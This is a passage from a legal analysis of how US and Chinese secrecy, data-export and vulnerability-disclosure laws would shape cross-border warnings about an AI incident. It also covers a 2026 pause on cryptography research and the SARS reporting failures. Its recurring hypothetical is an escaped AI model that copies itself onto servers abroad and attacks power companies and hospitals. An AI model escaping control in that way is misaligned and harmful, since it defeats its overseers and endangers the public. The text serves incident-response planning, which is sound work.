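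If item E were a nuclear weapon design instead of a chemical recipe, the developer might have Restricted Data on its computers as soon as the model wrote it. As under the export rules, it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the text. US officials could not simply give it to China, because sharing nuclear weapons data with another government requires a formal cooperation agreement, and the United States has none with China that covers such data.

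The best-known court case on whether the government can keep private people's own work secret began in 1979, when an American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had used public sources and interviews, but a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided the question, so the case is a weak precedent for the government, though a developer's lawyer would be reluctant to test it during an emergency.

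A company can also subject its own invention to a secrecy order by applying for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering a cipher device, but the government withdrew the order after protests. The Act would affect the sample report only if the developer had tried to patent something in item F. Most developers would probably keep their training methods as trade secrets instead.

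Section 798 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully give an unauthorised person classified information about American or foreign codes, about communications intelligence activities, or from the intercepted communications of a foreign government. The maximum sentence is ten years. The section applies to private citizens as well as officials, and prosecution under it is the most obvious criminal risk for anyone who passes on item H without permission.

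Under section 798, information is classified if a US agency has specifically designated it for limited distribution for national security reasons. Unlike Obama's order, that definition does not mention government ownership, so a prosecutor might argue that an agency could designate a company's own discovery about a government cipher. No case appears to have tested this argument, and a court might well reject it.

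### The cryptography episode of December 2026

Obama's order lists cryptography as a subject that can be classified, but companies now make important discoveries about it on their own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, and the company published both.

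Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

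VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google's research effectively stopped in November.

On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat but called for faster upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately urged those responsible for the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods,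 some of which many websites use.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement does not mention a pause.

Neither public statement describes the findings as classified. Officials could easily have argued that disclosure would cause damage, but the companies made the discoveries with their own models. The companies' silence about the methods therefore seems to be voluntary, at least formally. A developer might likewise agree to a government request not to discuss an AI incident with anyone abroad, even if no law required it.

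The NSA is considering firmer rules, according to Geo News. Researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. To classify the results under Obama's order, the government would need to own or control them, perhaps by paying companies to do the research. One source said some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work.

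OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such findings. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the same research and that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The case for secrecy is fairly strong while defenders are replacing weak encryption, because a published method would help attackers immediately. That case weakens over time, since the flaws are in mathematics that anyone can study.

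The episode also shows that a government can issue a useful warning without revealing the discovery behind it. Anyone in China could read the December announcement and start replacing the affected encryption, because safer standards already existed. An equally vague warning about an escaped model would be less useful to Chinese responders, because they would also need items B and C.

### Who can approve release to China

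Classified information can lawfully go to a foreign government, and Obama's order does not exclude any country by name. An agency holding another agency's information may share it abroad if the originating agency consents, if the President directs it, or if a statute or directive permits it. An official who shares classified information without authority can face criminal, civil and administrative penalties, including dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022). One statute forbids officials to give classified information to a foreign government's representative unless the President or the head of their agency has authorised it.

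The National Disclosure Policy governs classified military information. A committee led by the Defense Department oversees the policy and sets the highest classification level that officials may release to each country for each type of information. Release should support US foreign policy and bring the United States a benefit at least equal to the information's value. The recipient must also protect the information about as well as the United States would. The limits for individual countries are not public, but China's probably rule out releasing almost any classified military information. The two countries have no general agreement to protect each other's military secrets, and many of these secrets concern how the United States would fight China.

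Congress's defence authorisation act for 2000 also bars military exchanges with China's armed forces that would create a security risk through inappropriate exposure to certain subjects, including the release of classified information. It exempts search and rescue and humanitarian operations. Joint work by the two militaries to restore hospitals shut down by an escaped model might qualify. The act should not affect a call between civilian departments.

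Intelligence Community Directive 403, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2013, governs the sharing of national intelligence such as item H with foreign governments. Sharing must be lawful and clearly in the national interest. Designated officials at each intelligence agency can approve it, but they generally need the agreement of the agency that produced the intelligence. The directive distinguishes disclosure, which means showing or reading out information, from release, which means giving the recipient a copy to keep. For example, an NSA official who read one sentence of item H to a Chinese diplomat would be disclosing it, but sending the transcript would count as release.

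The United States could share classified information with China, though this would be unusual. It warned Iran in January 2024 and Russia that March about planned terrorist attacks, despite hostile relations with both. A President can disclose more than other officials can. In May 2017, Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence that a US ally had reportedly supplied. He probably had the power to do so, but the disclosure alarmed officials who feared that the ally would share less in future.

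If another government had supplied item H, US officials might need its consent before sharing it with China. The eCFR text requires consent when a treaty, agreement or other obligation calls for it. Britain or Australia might agree quickly if the model were also spreading through its hospitals, but asking would still add a step.

Even with approval, officials have to use a permitted route. Classified information normally goes to a foreign government through designated representatives, either by official US transmission methods or through a channel that the two governments' security authorities have agreed on. The US side must also get a signed receipt. The September announcements do not show whether the incident channel may carry classified information. If nobody has arranged for that in advance, an official could have permission to share a sentence of item H but no approved channel for sharing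 it.

### The emergency clause

Section 4.2(b) of Obama's order allows officials to share classified information more freely "in an emergency", a term the order does not define. The disclosure must be "necessary to respond to" one of two dangers. An official could hardly call disclosing item H necessary if the developer's unclassified list of addresses would let Chinese responders find the infected machines.

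One danger the clause covers is "an imminent threat to life". It does not specify whose life, so its plain wording covers patients in a Guangzhou hospital as well as patients in Chicago. A model that only copies files or uses up computing power would probably not be such a threat, unless it was about to disrupt something people's lives depended on.

The other is a threat that requires action "in defense of the homeland". This could cover an attack on the United States that had not yet put anyone's life at risk. If the escaped model were using Chinese servers to attack American power companies, telling Beijing where those servers were might help defend the United States.

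The "agency head or any designee" may approve the disclosure, so the head can delegate this power before an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for certain employees, according to FindLaw. The approval can cover information that another agency has marked as needing its prior permission. But the clause uses "may authorize", so nobody has a duty to share.

The recipient must be "an individual or individuals who are otherwise not eligible for access". There are reasonable arguments that this includes a Chinese official. Such an official is an individual who is not otherwise eligible, the clause does not require citizenship, and a narrow reading could lead to deaths in the very situations the clause covers.

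The rest of the order suggests that the emergency rule does not cover foreign officials. For sharing abroad, section 4.1 uses the term "foreign government", which it defines to include any part of such a government. A table in the eCFR also links the emergency rule to section 4.2 and the foreign disclosure rule to section 4.1. If officials could treat every member of a foreign ministry as an "individual", they could avoid the foreign disclosure rule in any emergency. The emergency rule's detailed conditions also suit an American rescue worker or engineer much better than a foreign official.

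| What section 2001.52 requires | Uncleared American engineer at the developer | Chinese official |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose only the "absolute minimum" | Tell her which machines to check | Give him the addresses, without the intercept |
| Limit the number of recipients | Name the members of her team | Hard to control once he reports to his ministry |
| Use approved government channels and the most secure fast method, or other means if time is short | Use a secure government office or phone | Use the incident channel, if suitable |
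| Explain what is classified and how to protect it; a federal body keeps physical custody except in extraordinary cases | Show her a document and take it back | Read it aloud |
| Brief the recipient and obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement | Give her a standard form | He can hardly promise not to tell his own government |
| Notify the originating agency within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency allows, and no later than 30 days after release | Straightforward | Straightforward |
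| The disclosure does not require declassification | She still may not repeat the information | Washington could not enforce this in Beijing |

The rule refers officials to the normal transmission methods, which include those for foreign governments. This is some evidence that its drafters did not mean to exclude foreigners completely. But the nondisclosure agreement is a serious problem for the broader reading, because the warning would serve its purpose only if a Chinese official passed it on, which would break the agreement.

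The clause could therefore plausibly cover a foreign expert helping with the response, such as a British engineer employed by the developer, but it is a poor basis for telling the Chinese government something. No published decision appears to settle the question. Before an incident happened, an agency head could ask the Attorney General for an interpretation, which the order allows, and the Director of National Intelligence could issue instructions on the emergency disclosure of intelligence.

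Officials may not need the emergency clause to share information with Beijing. If the President directs the disclosure or the originating agency consents, they can use the foreign disclosure rule without showing that anyone's life is in danger. The emergency clause may be more useful within the US. The NSA could use it to tell an uncleared engineer what item H shows, so that she could work out where the model would go next.

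### Sending items C and H

The developer can make item C easier to share by writing it from the start as a separate report for foreign readers. If the NSA adds observations, it can put them in a classified annex, which Obama's order calls for whenever practicable if only a small part of a document is classified. An official could then forward the developer's account to Beijing without spending time separating it from the intelligence while the model continued to spread.

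US officials would almost certainly refuse to send all of item H, but they might approve sharing a conclusion such as "we believe the model has reached three data centres in Guangdong". This conclusion would still be classified unless an authorised official declassified it, because paraphrasing classified information does not declassify it. Sharing it might also lead the Chinese government to look for a compromised phone or network.

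The safest alternative is to find the same data centres some other way, such as by having the developer search its logs for connections to the escaped copies and report any addresses it finds. Those addresses would be the developer's own information, even if item H also contained them. This would not work if the NSA secretly gave the engineer the list to present as her own discovery, since the list would still be classified. But officials could ask the developer early on to search all its logs, without saying what they expected it to find.

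## What counts as a state secret in China

A Chinese official who takes the American call may want to reply that the model has also reached a data centre in Shanghai. He would first have to consider the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in February 2024. The law would matter even more if the model were Chinese and Beijing had to warn Washington. No Chinese authority appears to have explained publicly how the law applies to an AI incident, so the answers here for the sample report are inferences from the general rules.

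### The definition and the subjects it covers

The official text of China's secrecy law, published by Xinhua as *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. NPC Observer's side-by-side comparison, *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), shows that the 2010 law used the same definition. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), the definition's ambiguity leaves the government a good deal of discretion. The 2024 version still seems to be current, since a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), listed no later revision in March 2026.

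The law lists seven subjects: major decisions on state affairs; defence and the armed forces; diplomacy; economic and social development; science and technology; national security work and criminal investigations; and anything else the national secrecy agency adds. The fifth covers "secret matters" in science and technology, so an engineer cannot tell from the list which technology is secret. Information on any of these subjects is a state secret if leaking it might harm China's security or interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or similar fields. By contrast, a US official can classify information only if they expect its disclosure to cause damage and can describe that damage.

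The entry on diplomacy includes secrets that China has promised another country it will keep. If Washington shared part of item H, the intercept, in confidence, that part could become a Chinese state secret too. This status would give it some protection in China but also limit which Chinese responders could use it.

China classifies state secrets at three levels, based on the harm a leak would do: especially serious harm for "top secret" matters, serious harm for "highly secret" ones, and harm for "secret" ones. Secrecy normally lasts up to 30, 20 and 10 years respectively. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) translates the two lower levels as "secret" and "confidential" instead.

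### Who decides, and what happens in doubtful cases

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, alone or with the relevant ministry, draws up lists of what is secret in each field. The Central Military Commission does this for military matters. These lists are much more specific than the law, because they give each matter's secrecy level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. But under the agency's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), a list is published only to those it concerns and may itself be secret, so a developer's lawyer might be unable to read the rules she has to apply.

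In each government body, the head or someone the head appoints approves the classification. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels, while city governments can use only the lower two. A body without the necessary power must first protect the information, then immediately refer it to a higher body. The police and state security agencies classify matters that arise in their own work.

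An AI incident may well not appear on any list. The State Council's implementing regulations, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), cover matters that are unlisted but seem to meet the law's test. The body holding such a matter proposes a secrecy level, protects the matter at that level and has 10 working days to refer it to the secrecy agency or its provincial office, which then has another 10 working days to decide. An official could therefore wait four weeks to learn whether they may discuss the incident.

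A senior body can act faster because the classification rules allow it to correct a junior body's decision directly and, if necessary, to widen the group that may know a secret. A central ministry could probably clear a fact for release in one evening if its leaders wanted to.

If the consequences are serious, the law provides for disciplining officials who fail to classify something they should have, as well as those who classify something they shouldn't have. But officials may reasonably fear classifying too little more than classifying too much, because investigators can trace a leak more easily than they can show that a warning withheld as secret would have prevented harm.

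### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a category below state secrets, called "work secrets". These are matters that a government body, or another organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in its work, and that would have some adverse effect if leaked. The Counter-Espionage Law had already used the term in 2023. Each central government body now has to list the work secrets in its field, and staff can face discipline for a serious leak.

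Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly binds government staff. If so, it would do little to stop a Chinese developer from describing its own model, but it could stop a ministry official from sending an American counterpart a draft damage assessment. The threshold of "some adverse effect" is low enough that embarrassment might meet it.

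### Giving a secret to a foreign government

Chinese law allows officials to share state secrets with foreigners. The 2024 law refers them to other state rules, and the implementing regulations require a review, a confidentiality agreement and checks that the recipient protects the information. These conditions also apply when an organisation in China employs a foreigner who needs to know a secret. If another body classified the information, the official generally needs that body's consent too.

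As with the American nondisclosure form, one diplomat's promise would not help, so the two sides would need an agreement that covers the governments as a whole. They would also need a suitably protected line, because the law forbids sending state secrets over the internet or by phone without the required protection. Taking secret documents out of the country requires approval. The September announcements do not show whether the incident channel meets China's standards.

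Neither the law nor the regulations contain an emergency clause like the one in Obama's order. The regulations offer rewards to people who protect state secrets in an emergency. They also give government bodies 24 hours to report a suspected leak, but set no deadline for warning anyone about a danger that a secret concerns.

Publication may be the simplest way around these conditions. When a government body officially announces something it kept secret while dealing with it, the announcement also declassifies it. If a ministry announced that a model had escaped, Chinese engineers could then repeat that fact to Americans without a confidentiality agreement.

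### The Counter-Espionage Law

Information that nobody has classified can still be risky to share. Article 4 of China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include stealing or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or any other document or data "related to national security or interests". The article covers other overseas organisations as well as spy agencies, and anyone in China who acts "in collusion" with them, so the foreign party could be an American AI developer.

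The law does not define "related to national security or interests". CBL Translations, a translation firm, explains that "intelligence" in Chinese criminal law means anything that affects state security or the national interest and may not be disclosed. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that the new wording could cover any document or data. China's Ministry of State Security replied that the law targets a very small number of illegal acts, according to Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations that China's Counter-Espionage Law poses data security* (2023).

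The ministry may be right that it rarely brings cases, but its statement does not narrow the law's wording. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou emails an American developer a log of what an escaped model did inside a Chinese power company. She could argue that she was reporting an accident and did nothing illegal or collusive, but she would still depend on the judgment of state security officers. They can stop a suspect from leaving the country, as well as any Chinese citizen who they think might harm national security once abroad, so she might be unable to join investigators in Washington.

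She would be much safer if a ministry sent the log, or told her in writing to send it. The definition of espionage covers providing information illegally, so an authorised warning between governments should not count as espionage.

### Three differences from US classification

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can a private company's discovery become secret? | Not normally, unless the government owns or controls it | Not if it is only a trade secret, but officials may be able to classify the incident |
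| Can this happen after someone has shared it? | Officials can classify the government's copy, but not the company's original | The secrecy agency can rule in a leak case on whether the matter was secret |
| How can a sender check beforehand? | Look for a marking or ask the agency; if officials have significant doubt, they should not classify it | Ask the responsible body, which protects a doubtful matter while it waits for a decision |

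China's classification rules forbid officials from classifying trade secrets as state secrets. This rule protects trade secrets less securely than its American counterpart, because Chinese law classifies "matters" and does not require the government to own or control the information. If a ministry classified a whole incident, it might argue that the developer's own notes were secret because they described the same matter. Every company and citizen in China has a duty to protect state secrets, whereas the penalties in Obama's classification order apply to officials, contractors and a few other groups.

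A company can also come under the secrecy rules by doing classified work for the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. Other companies that deal with these bodies still have to be careful about what they receive from them.

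A sender cannot fully remove the risk that information will be ruled a state secret after it is shared. Officials are supposed to classify a secret when it first arises, but in a leak case investigators can ask the secrecy agency or its provincial office whether the information was a state secret and at what level. The office has 30 days to answer and can take another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts. It has to apply the existing law and lists, so it should not invent a new category of secret. But it could presumably find that an unmarked document contained something on a list the sender had never seen.

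A private developer may also have no formal way to find out in advance whether information is a state secret. The procedure for doubtful matters covers government bodies and organisations that already handle state secrets. Other companies would probably have to ask their regulator, which could then refer the question.

### What secrecy law did during SARS

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, tested China's secrecy rules. The first known case appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. The disease infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774, according to Liu's *Regulating SARS in China*.

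ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* describes a January 1996 rule that made the gravest infectious diseases "highly secret" from the first case until the official announcement. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) describes a broader rule that made any outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then risked punishment for leaking. A separate ministry notice from 1989 barred people from giving epidemic information to foreign media without permission.

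On 27 January 2003, investigators sent Guangdong's health bureau a "top secret" report on the SARS outbreak. For three days, nobody with authority to open it was available. The classification also prevented the bureau from discussing the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. The Ministry of Health informed the World Health Organization (WHO) and provincial health bureaus of the outbreak around 7 February. Guangdong told the public on 11 February, nearly three months after the first case, that 305 people had fallen ill and five had died.

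The classification therefore caused a delay of about two weeks at a critical time. The damage this did is harder to judge, because the report did not warn that the disease was highly contagious and its readers might not have acted quickly anyway. Ten days after the public announcement, an infected Guangdong doctor travelled to Hong Kong and infected at least 16 people at his hotel, some of whom carried the disease to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam. By then the outbreak was no longer secret, but officials had assured everyone that Guangzhou was safe.

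Secrecy law had even less to do with what happened next. On 3 April, the health minister reported only 12 cases in Beijing, but Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, had found 146 in three military hospitals. The city government hid the true figures even from the Communist Party's leaders, although secrecy law doesn't stop officials from informing superiors who are entitled to know. Officials had other reasons to hide bad news. It could hurt their chances of promotion or the local economy, and China's legislature was meeting in Beijing in March to install a new government. Press controls also hampered a WHO system that searched online news for signs of disease, according to CECC's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*.

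Officials twice defended their silence by pointing out that SARS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases. Liu rejects this excuse and concludes that officials ignored adequate laws, because rules under the 1989 disease law already required local health departments to report unknown diseases promptly. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* treats both the missing entry and the ministry's control over announcements as real loopholes. Both explanations are plausible. The law kept conscientious officials from warning their neighbours for days and gave others an excuse to stay silent for weeks.

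*China Confronts 'New World Order'* explains that China also had no international duty to report SARS, because the health regulations then in force did not list the disease. The incident channel could have a similar gap, since the two governments have not said which AI incidents they must report.

The government removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor from office on 20 April. Regulations that took effect on 12 May gave provinces one hour to report an emergency to the Ministry of Health and required cases to reach the central government within nine hours. Provinces also had to inform their neighbours. Officials who concealed an outbreak could lose their posts, and those whose concealment spread the disease could go to prison for up to three years. In August 2004, the legislature added SARS to the list of diseases and required regular public announcements.

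These reforms sped up reports to Beijing much more than reports from Beijing to anyone else. Neither the May regulations nor the 2004 law set a deadline for the central government to tell the public. Liu also doubted that local health officials would use a new "fast track" to the central government, because they would be bypassing the local leaders who had appointed them. deLisle (2004) writes in *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* that the crisis led to calls for a freer flow of information, while China's leaders concluded that stronger laws and institutions of the existing kind would have reduced the danger.

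### Items A, C and F from a Chinese developer

Suppose the sample report came instead from a private Chinese developer whose model has copied itself onto computers in several countries, including the United States. The developer wants to warn the US government.

Item A, the fact of the incident with times and places, should be the easiest to share. The classification rules forbid officials to classify information whose spread they cannot control or that the public needs to know widely. News of a model that American companies are already finding on their own servers seems to be beyond officials' control. But under its SARS rules, China treated even the existence of an emergency as secret until a ministry announced it, and it might do the same for AI incidents through a list that outsiders cannot read. The developer would be wise to get its regulator's agreement before sending even item A.

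The places in item A may need separate treatment, because a list of infected machines in Chinese ministries could be a state secret, while a list of those in California is very unlikely to be one. As in the United States, officials can also classify a combination of individually harmless facts, such as a complete map of affected Chinese power stations. The developer could send the American addresses first and leave the Chinese ones to the government.

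Whether item C is a state secret depends on where the model acted. The developer's record of what the model did on rented servers in Singapore would probably not be one, but an account of what it read on a Chinese government network probably would be. If the police opened a criminal investigation, they could also classify what they found, and the developer might then be unsure which parts of its own account it could still share. Dated records would help here too, though they would not settle whether the Counter-Espionage Law applied.

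Item F covers the training methods and the safeguard that failed. If these are only the developer's trade secrets, officials are not allowed to classify them, although China's rules on technology exports may still require approval. But if the developer built the model under a classified state research project, the organisations involved should, under the classification rules, mark the specific secret parts wherever they can identify them. If they marked the training method but not the safeguard, the developer would have a much better chance of getting a description of the failure cleared for release to Washington.

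## China's rules on data, software flaws and AI technology exports

Even if the description of the failed safeguard contains no state secrets, the Chinese developer's lawyer still has to check it against China's restrictions on sending certain data abroad, telling foreigners about unfixed software flaws and exporting certain technologies. Some of these rules also require the developer to report to its own government within days or hours. As with the secrecy law, the answers for the sample report are inferences from the general rules.

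### Important data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, ranks data by the harm its leak or misuse could do. The most sensitive category, "core data", concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data ranks below it and could harm national security, the economy or the public if leaked or misused. Under the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, data counts as important only if the potential harm is direct and the data either concerns a specific field, group or region or reaches a certain precision and scale. A detailed map of a city's power network could easily qualify, but one address on that network probably would not.

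A company that wants to send important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the regulator's 2022 assessment measures, a provincial office has five working days to check that the application is complete. The national office then has seven working days to decide whether to accept it and another 45 to carry out the assessment, or longer in complicated cases. Together these steps can take more than 11 weeks. The company must also submit its contract or other legal agreement with the foreign recipient, and a company trying to warn the US government overnight will not have one.

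However, many AI developers may not have to follow this procedure. Since March 2024, a company has not had to apply for an assessment of important data unless a government department or region has told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important. A power company is much more likely than a private AI developer to have received such a notice. This rule gives developers more certainty than the secrecy law does, because that law's lists may be secret.

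The developer could still hold someone else's important data without knowing it. If the escaped model copied files from a Chinese power company, the developer's logs might contain parts of them. Sending important data abroad illegally can cost a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in serious cases, so the lawyer would want someone to check the logs before the developer sent them abroad.

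Item B, the network addresses and file fingerprints, might also include personal data. A Chinese national standard lists network addresses as an example of personal information, since an address may be traceable to a particular household. But under the 2024 rules, most companies can send the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without an assessment or a standard contract. A list of a few thousand infected machines should fall within that limit.

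### When the recipient is a court or the police

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is stricter, because it covers all data stored in China, however harmless. It sets out how Chinese authorities handle requests for data from foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies, and forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving such bodies data stored in China without approval from the competent authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious, and may lose its business licence.

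Whether a voluntary warning to the US government needs approval depends first on which agency receives it. The State Department is a foreign ministry and should normally fall outside Article 36, but the FBI clearly falls within it. The Commerce Department is harder to classify because the Chinese term for law enforcement can include regulators, and the department's export control bureau, BIS, has its own enforcement agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, mainly helps others defend their networks, but it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which also has police powers. The September announcements do not specify which of these bodies would receive warnings through the incident channel.

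A cautious lawyer would assume that the developer needs approval under Article 36 to send its logs to the FBI, even on its own initiative. The developer might argue that the article concerns only requests, and that nobody requested the warning. The article's first sentence gives this argument some support, but the ban itself does not mention a request, and it would be easy to evade if an American investigator could invite a company to volunteer its data.

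The law is less clear if the developer writes to the State Department expecting it to forward the message to the FBI. Article 36 does not address forwarding, but Chinese officials might treat this as evading the ban. The developer could reduce this risk by sending only what network defenders need and omitting information about who might be to blame.

If the FBI opened a criminal investigation into the escape, China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance could also apply. It forbids people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign countries for criminal proceedings without approval. The ban applies whichever American agency receives the evidence.

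Where the data is stored also matters. If the model ran on rented servers in Singapore, Article 36 should not cover the logs there, but if the developer copies them to Hangzhou, that copy is data stored in China. An incident team could therefore warn foreigners more easily if it analysed logs held abroad without copying them to China.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains a matching ban for personal data. The 2024 rules exempt companies from the usual export procedures when they must send personal data abroad to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency, but do not state that this exemption overrides Article 41. If a Chinese developer found messages in its logs threatening an American hospital, it could probably send the hospital the names of those in danger, but might still need approval to send them to the FBI.

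### Software flaws

Regulations that took effect in September 2021 cover item D, the unfixed software flaw. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued them. The regulations impose different duties on companies that make products, companies that run networks and people who look for flaws.

A product's maker must verify a reported flaw, fix it promptly and tell affected users. It must also report the flaw to an MIIT platform within two days. If the flaw is in another company's component, the maker must notify that company immediately. The regulations require network operators to fix flaws but not to report them within two days, and only encourage independent researchers to report flaws to MIIT.

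A separate clause bars people and organisations that discover or collect flaws from giving information about an undisclosed flaw to any overseas organisation or individual other than the product's maker. If the escaped model used an unknown flaw in Microsoft software, the Chinese developer could describe the flaw to Microsoft, but not to the US government. The clause makes no exception for foreign governments or emergencies.

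The lawyer should probably assume that the ban on giving "undisclosed" flaws to foreigners covers private messages. Publishing a flaw discloses it to everyone, so the ban would achieve little if it applied only to publication. The clause could arguably be read more narrowly, because it belongs to an article about people who release information on flaws to the public, and a confidential warning to one government is not a public release.

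The developer may be able to publish the flaw instead. It normally has to wait until the maker has a fix, and must publish the fix or other protective measures along with the flaw. To publish earlier, the developer and the maker must jointly assess the need and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then make their own assessment. The regulations set no deadline for the ministries' assessment.

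If the flawed product is American, the Chinese developer can take a simpler route and tell the maker. The maker can then tell the US government, because the Chinese regulations do not restrict what an American company does with the report in the United States. This could take only a few hours. The route is not available if the product is Chinese, even if American hospitals use it, although the Chinese maker would still have to tell its affected users about the risk and the fix.

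These rules also matter to an American developer sending item D to China. Under the EAR, it can normally describe a flaw to a Chinese software company without a license, but that company would then have to tell MIIT within two days. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that flaws reported to MIIT also reach the Ministry of State Security, whose work includes hacking foreign targets. If the same flaw existed on thousands of American computers, Chinese spies might be able to use it before anyone fixed it.

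A government can have legitimate reasons for wanting early notice of flaws, since it has networks to protect. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already using them. Such flaws are less valuable to a spy agency because someone else has already found them. China's reporting duty also covers flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

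### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, reported a serious flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The free software records what other programs do. The flaw let an attacker take control of a computer by sending it a short piece of text. Details became public on 9 December, before many users could install a fix, and attackers around the world began exploiting the flaw.

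MIIT said other cybersecurity specialists had reported the flaw to its platform that day. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner of the platform for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed normal industry practice by telling Apache, and that the company had not realised at first how serious the flaw was. It promised to improve its handling of such reports.

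Alibaba Cloud's reported offence was failing to tell MIIT about the Log4j flaw. The case is often described as a punishment for telling foreigners first, but the 2021 regulations expressly allow a researcher to tell a product's maker. It is unclear whether the two-day duty applied, because Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j but may have used it in its own products. MIIT does not appear to have published a finding that the company broke a particular article, and the suspension was not a fine.

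Other companies could still see that the ministry expected to hear about important flaws early, whatever the regulations' exact wording. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, warned in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that the two-day rule could let the Chinese government learn of flaws before software makers had fixed them. If Alibaba Cloud had reported the Log4j flaw to MIIT on 26 November, the ministry would have known about it almost two weeks before the public did.

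A developer with an AI incident would probably call MIIT before, or at the same time as, the foreign software maker. That call may not delay the warning to the software maker much. But if an official asks the developer to wait before telling anyone else, the developer will find it hard to refuse, even if the regulations allow disclosure.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident to the Chinese government

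China's internet regulator issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, and they took effect that November. They require organisations that run networks in China to report serious incidents quickly, with a deadline that depends on who runs the affected network.

| Who runs the network | Who receives the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The agency that supervises it, and the police | One hour |
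| Central government or Communist Party body | The cybersecurity office of its own department | Two hours |
| Other operators, including most AI developers | The internet regulator's provincial office | Four hours |

These deadlines apply to incidents in the top three of four severity levels. An incident can reach the third level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The report should describe what happened, the likely cause and what the operator has done. The operator can send the basic facts first and add the rest later, but it must submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

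The measures define an incident broadly enough to include one caused by an escaped AI model, though they do not mention AI models specifically. The cause may be human action, an attack, a software defect or several other things, but the incident must harm networks, information systems or data and have a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. If a model damaged a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it just as it would if a person had caused the damage.

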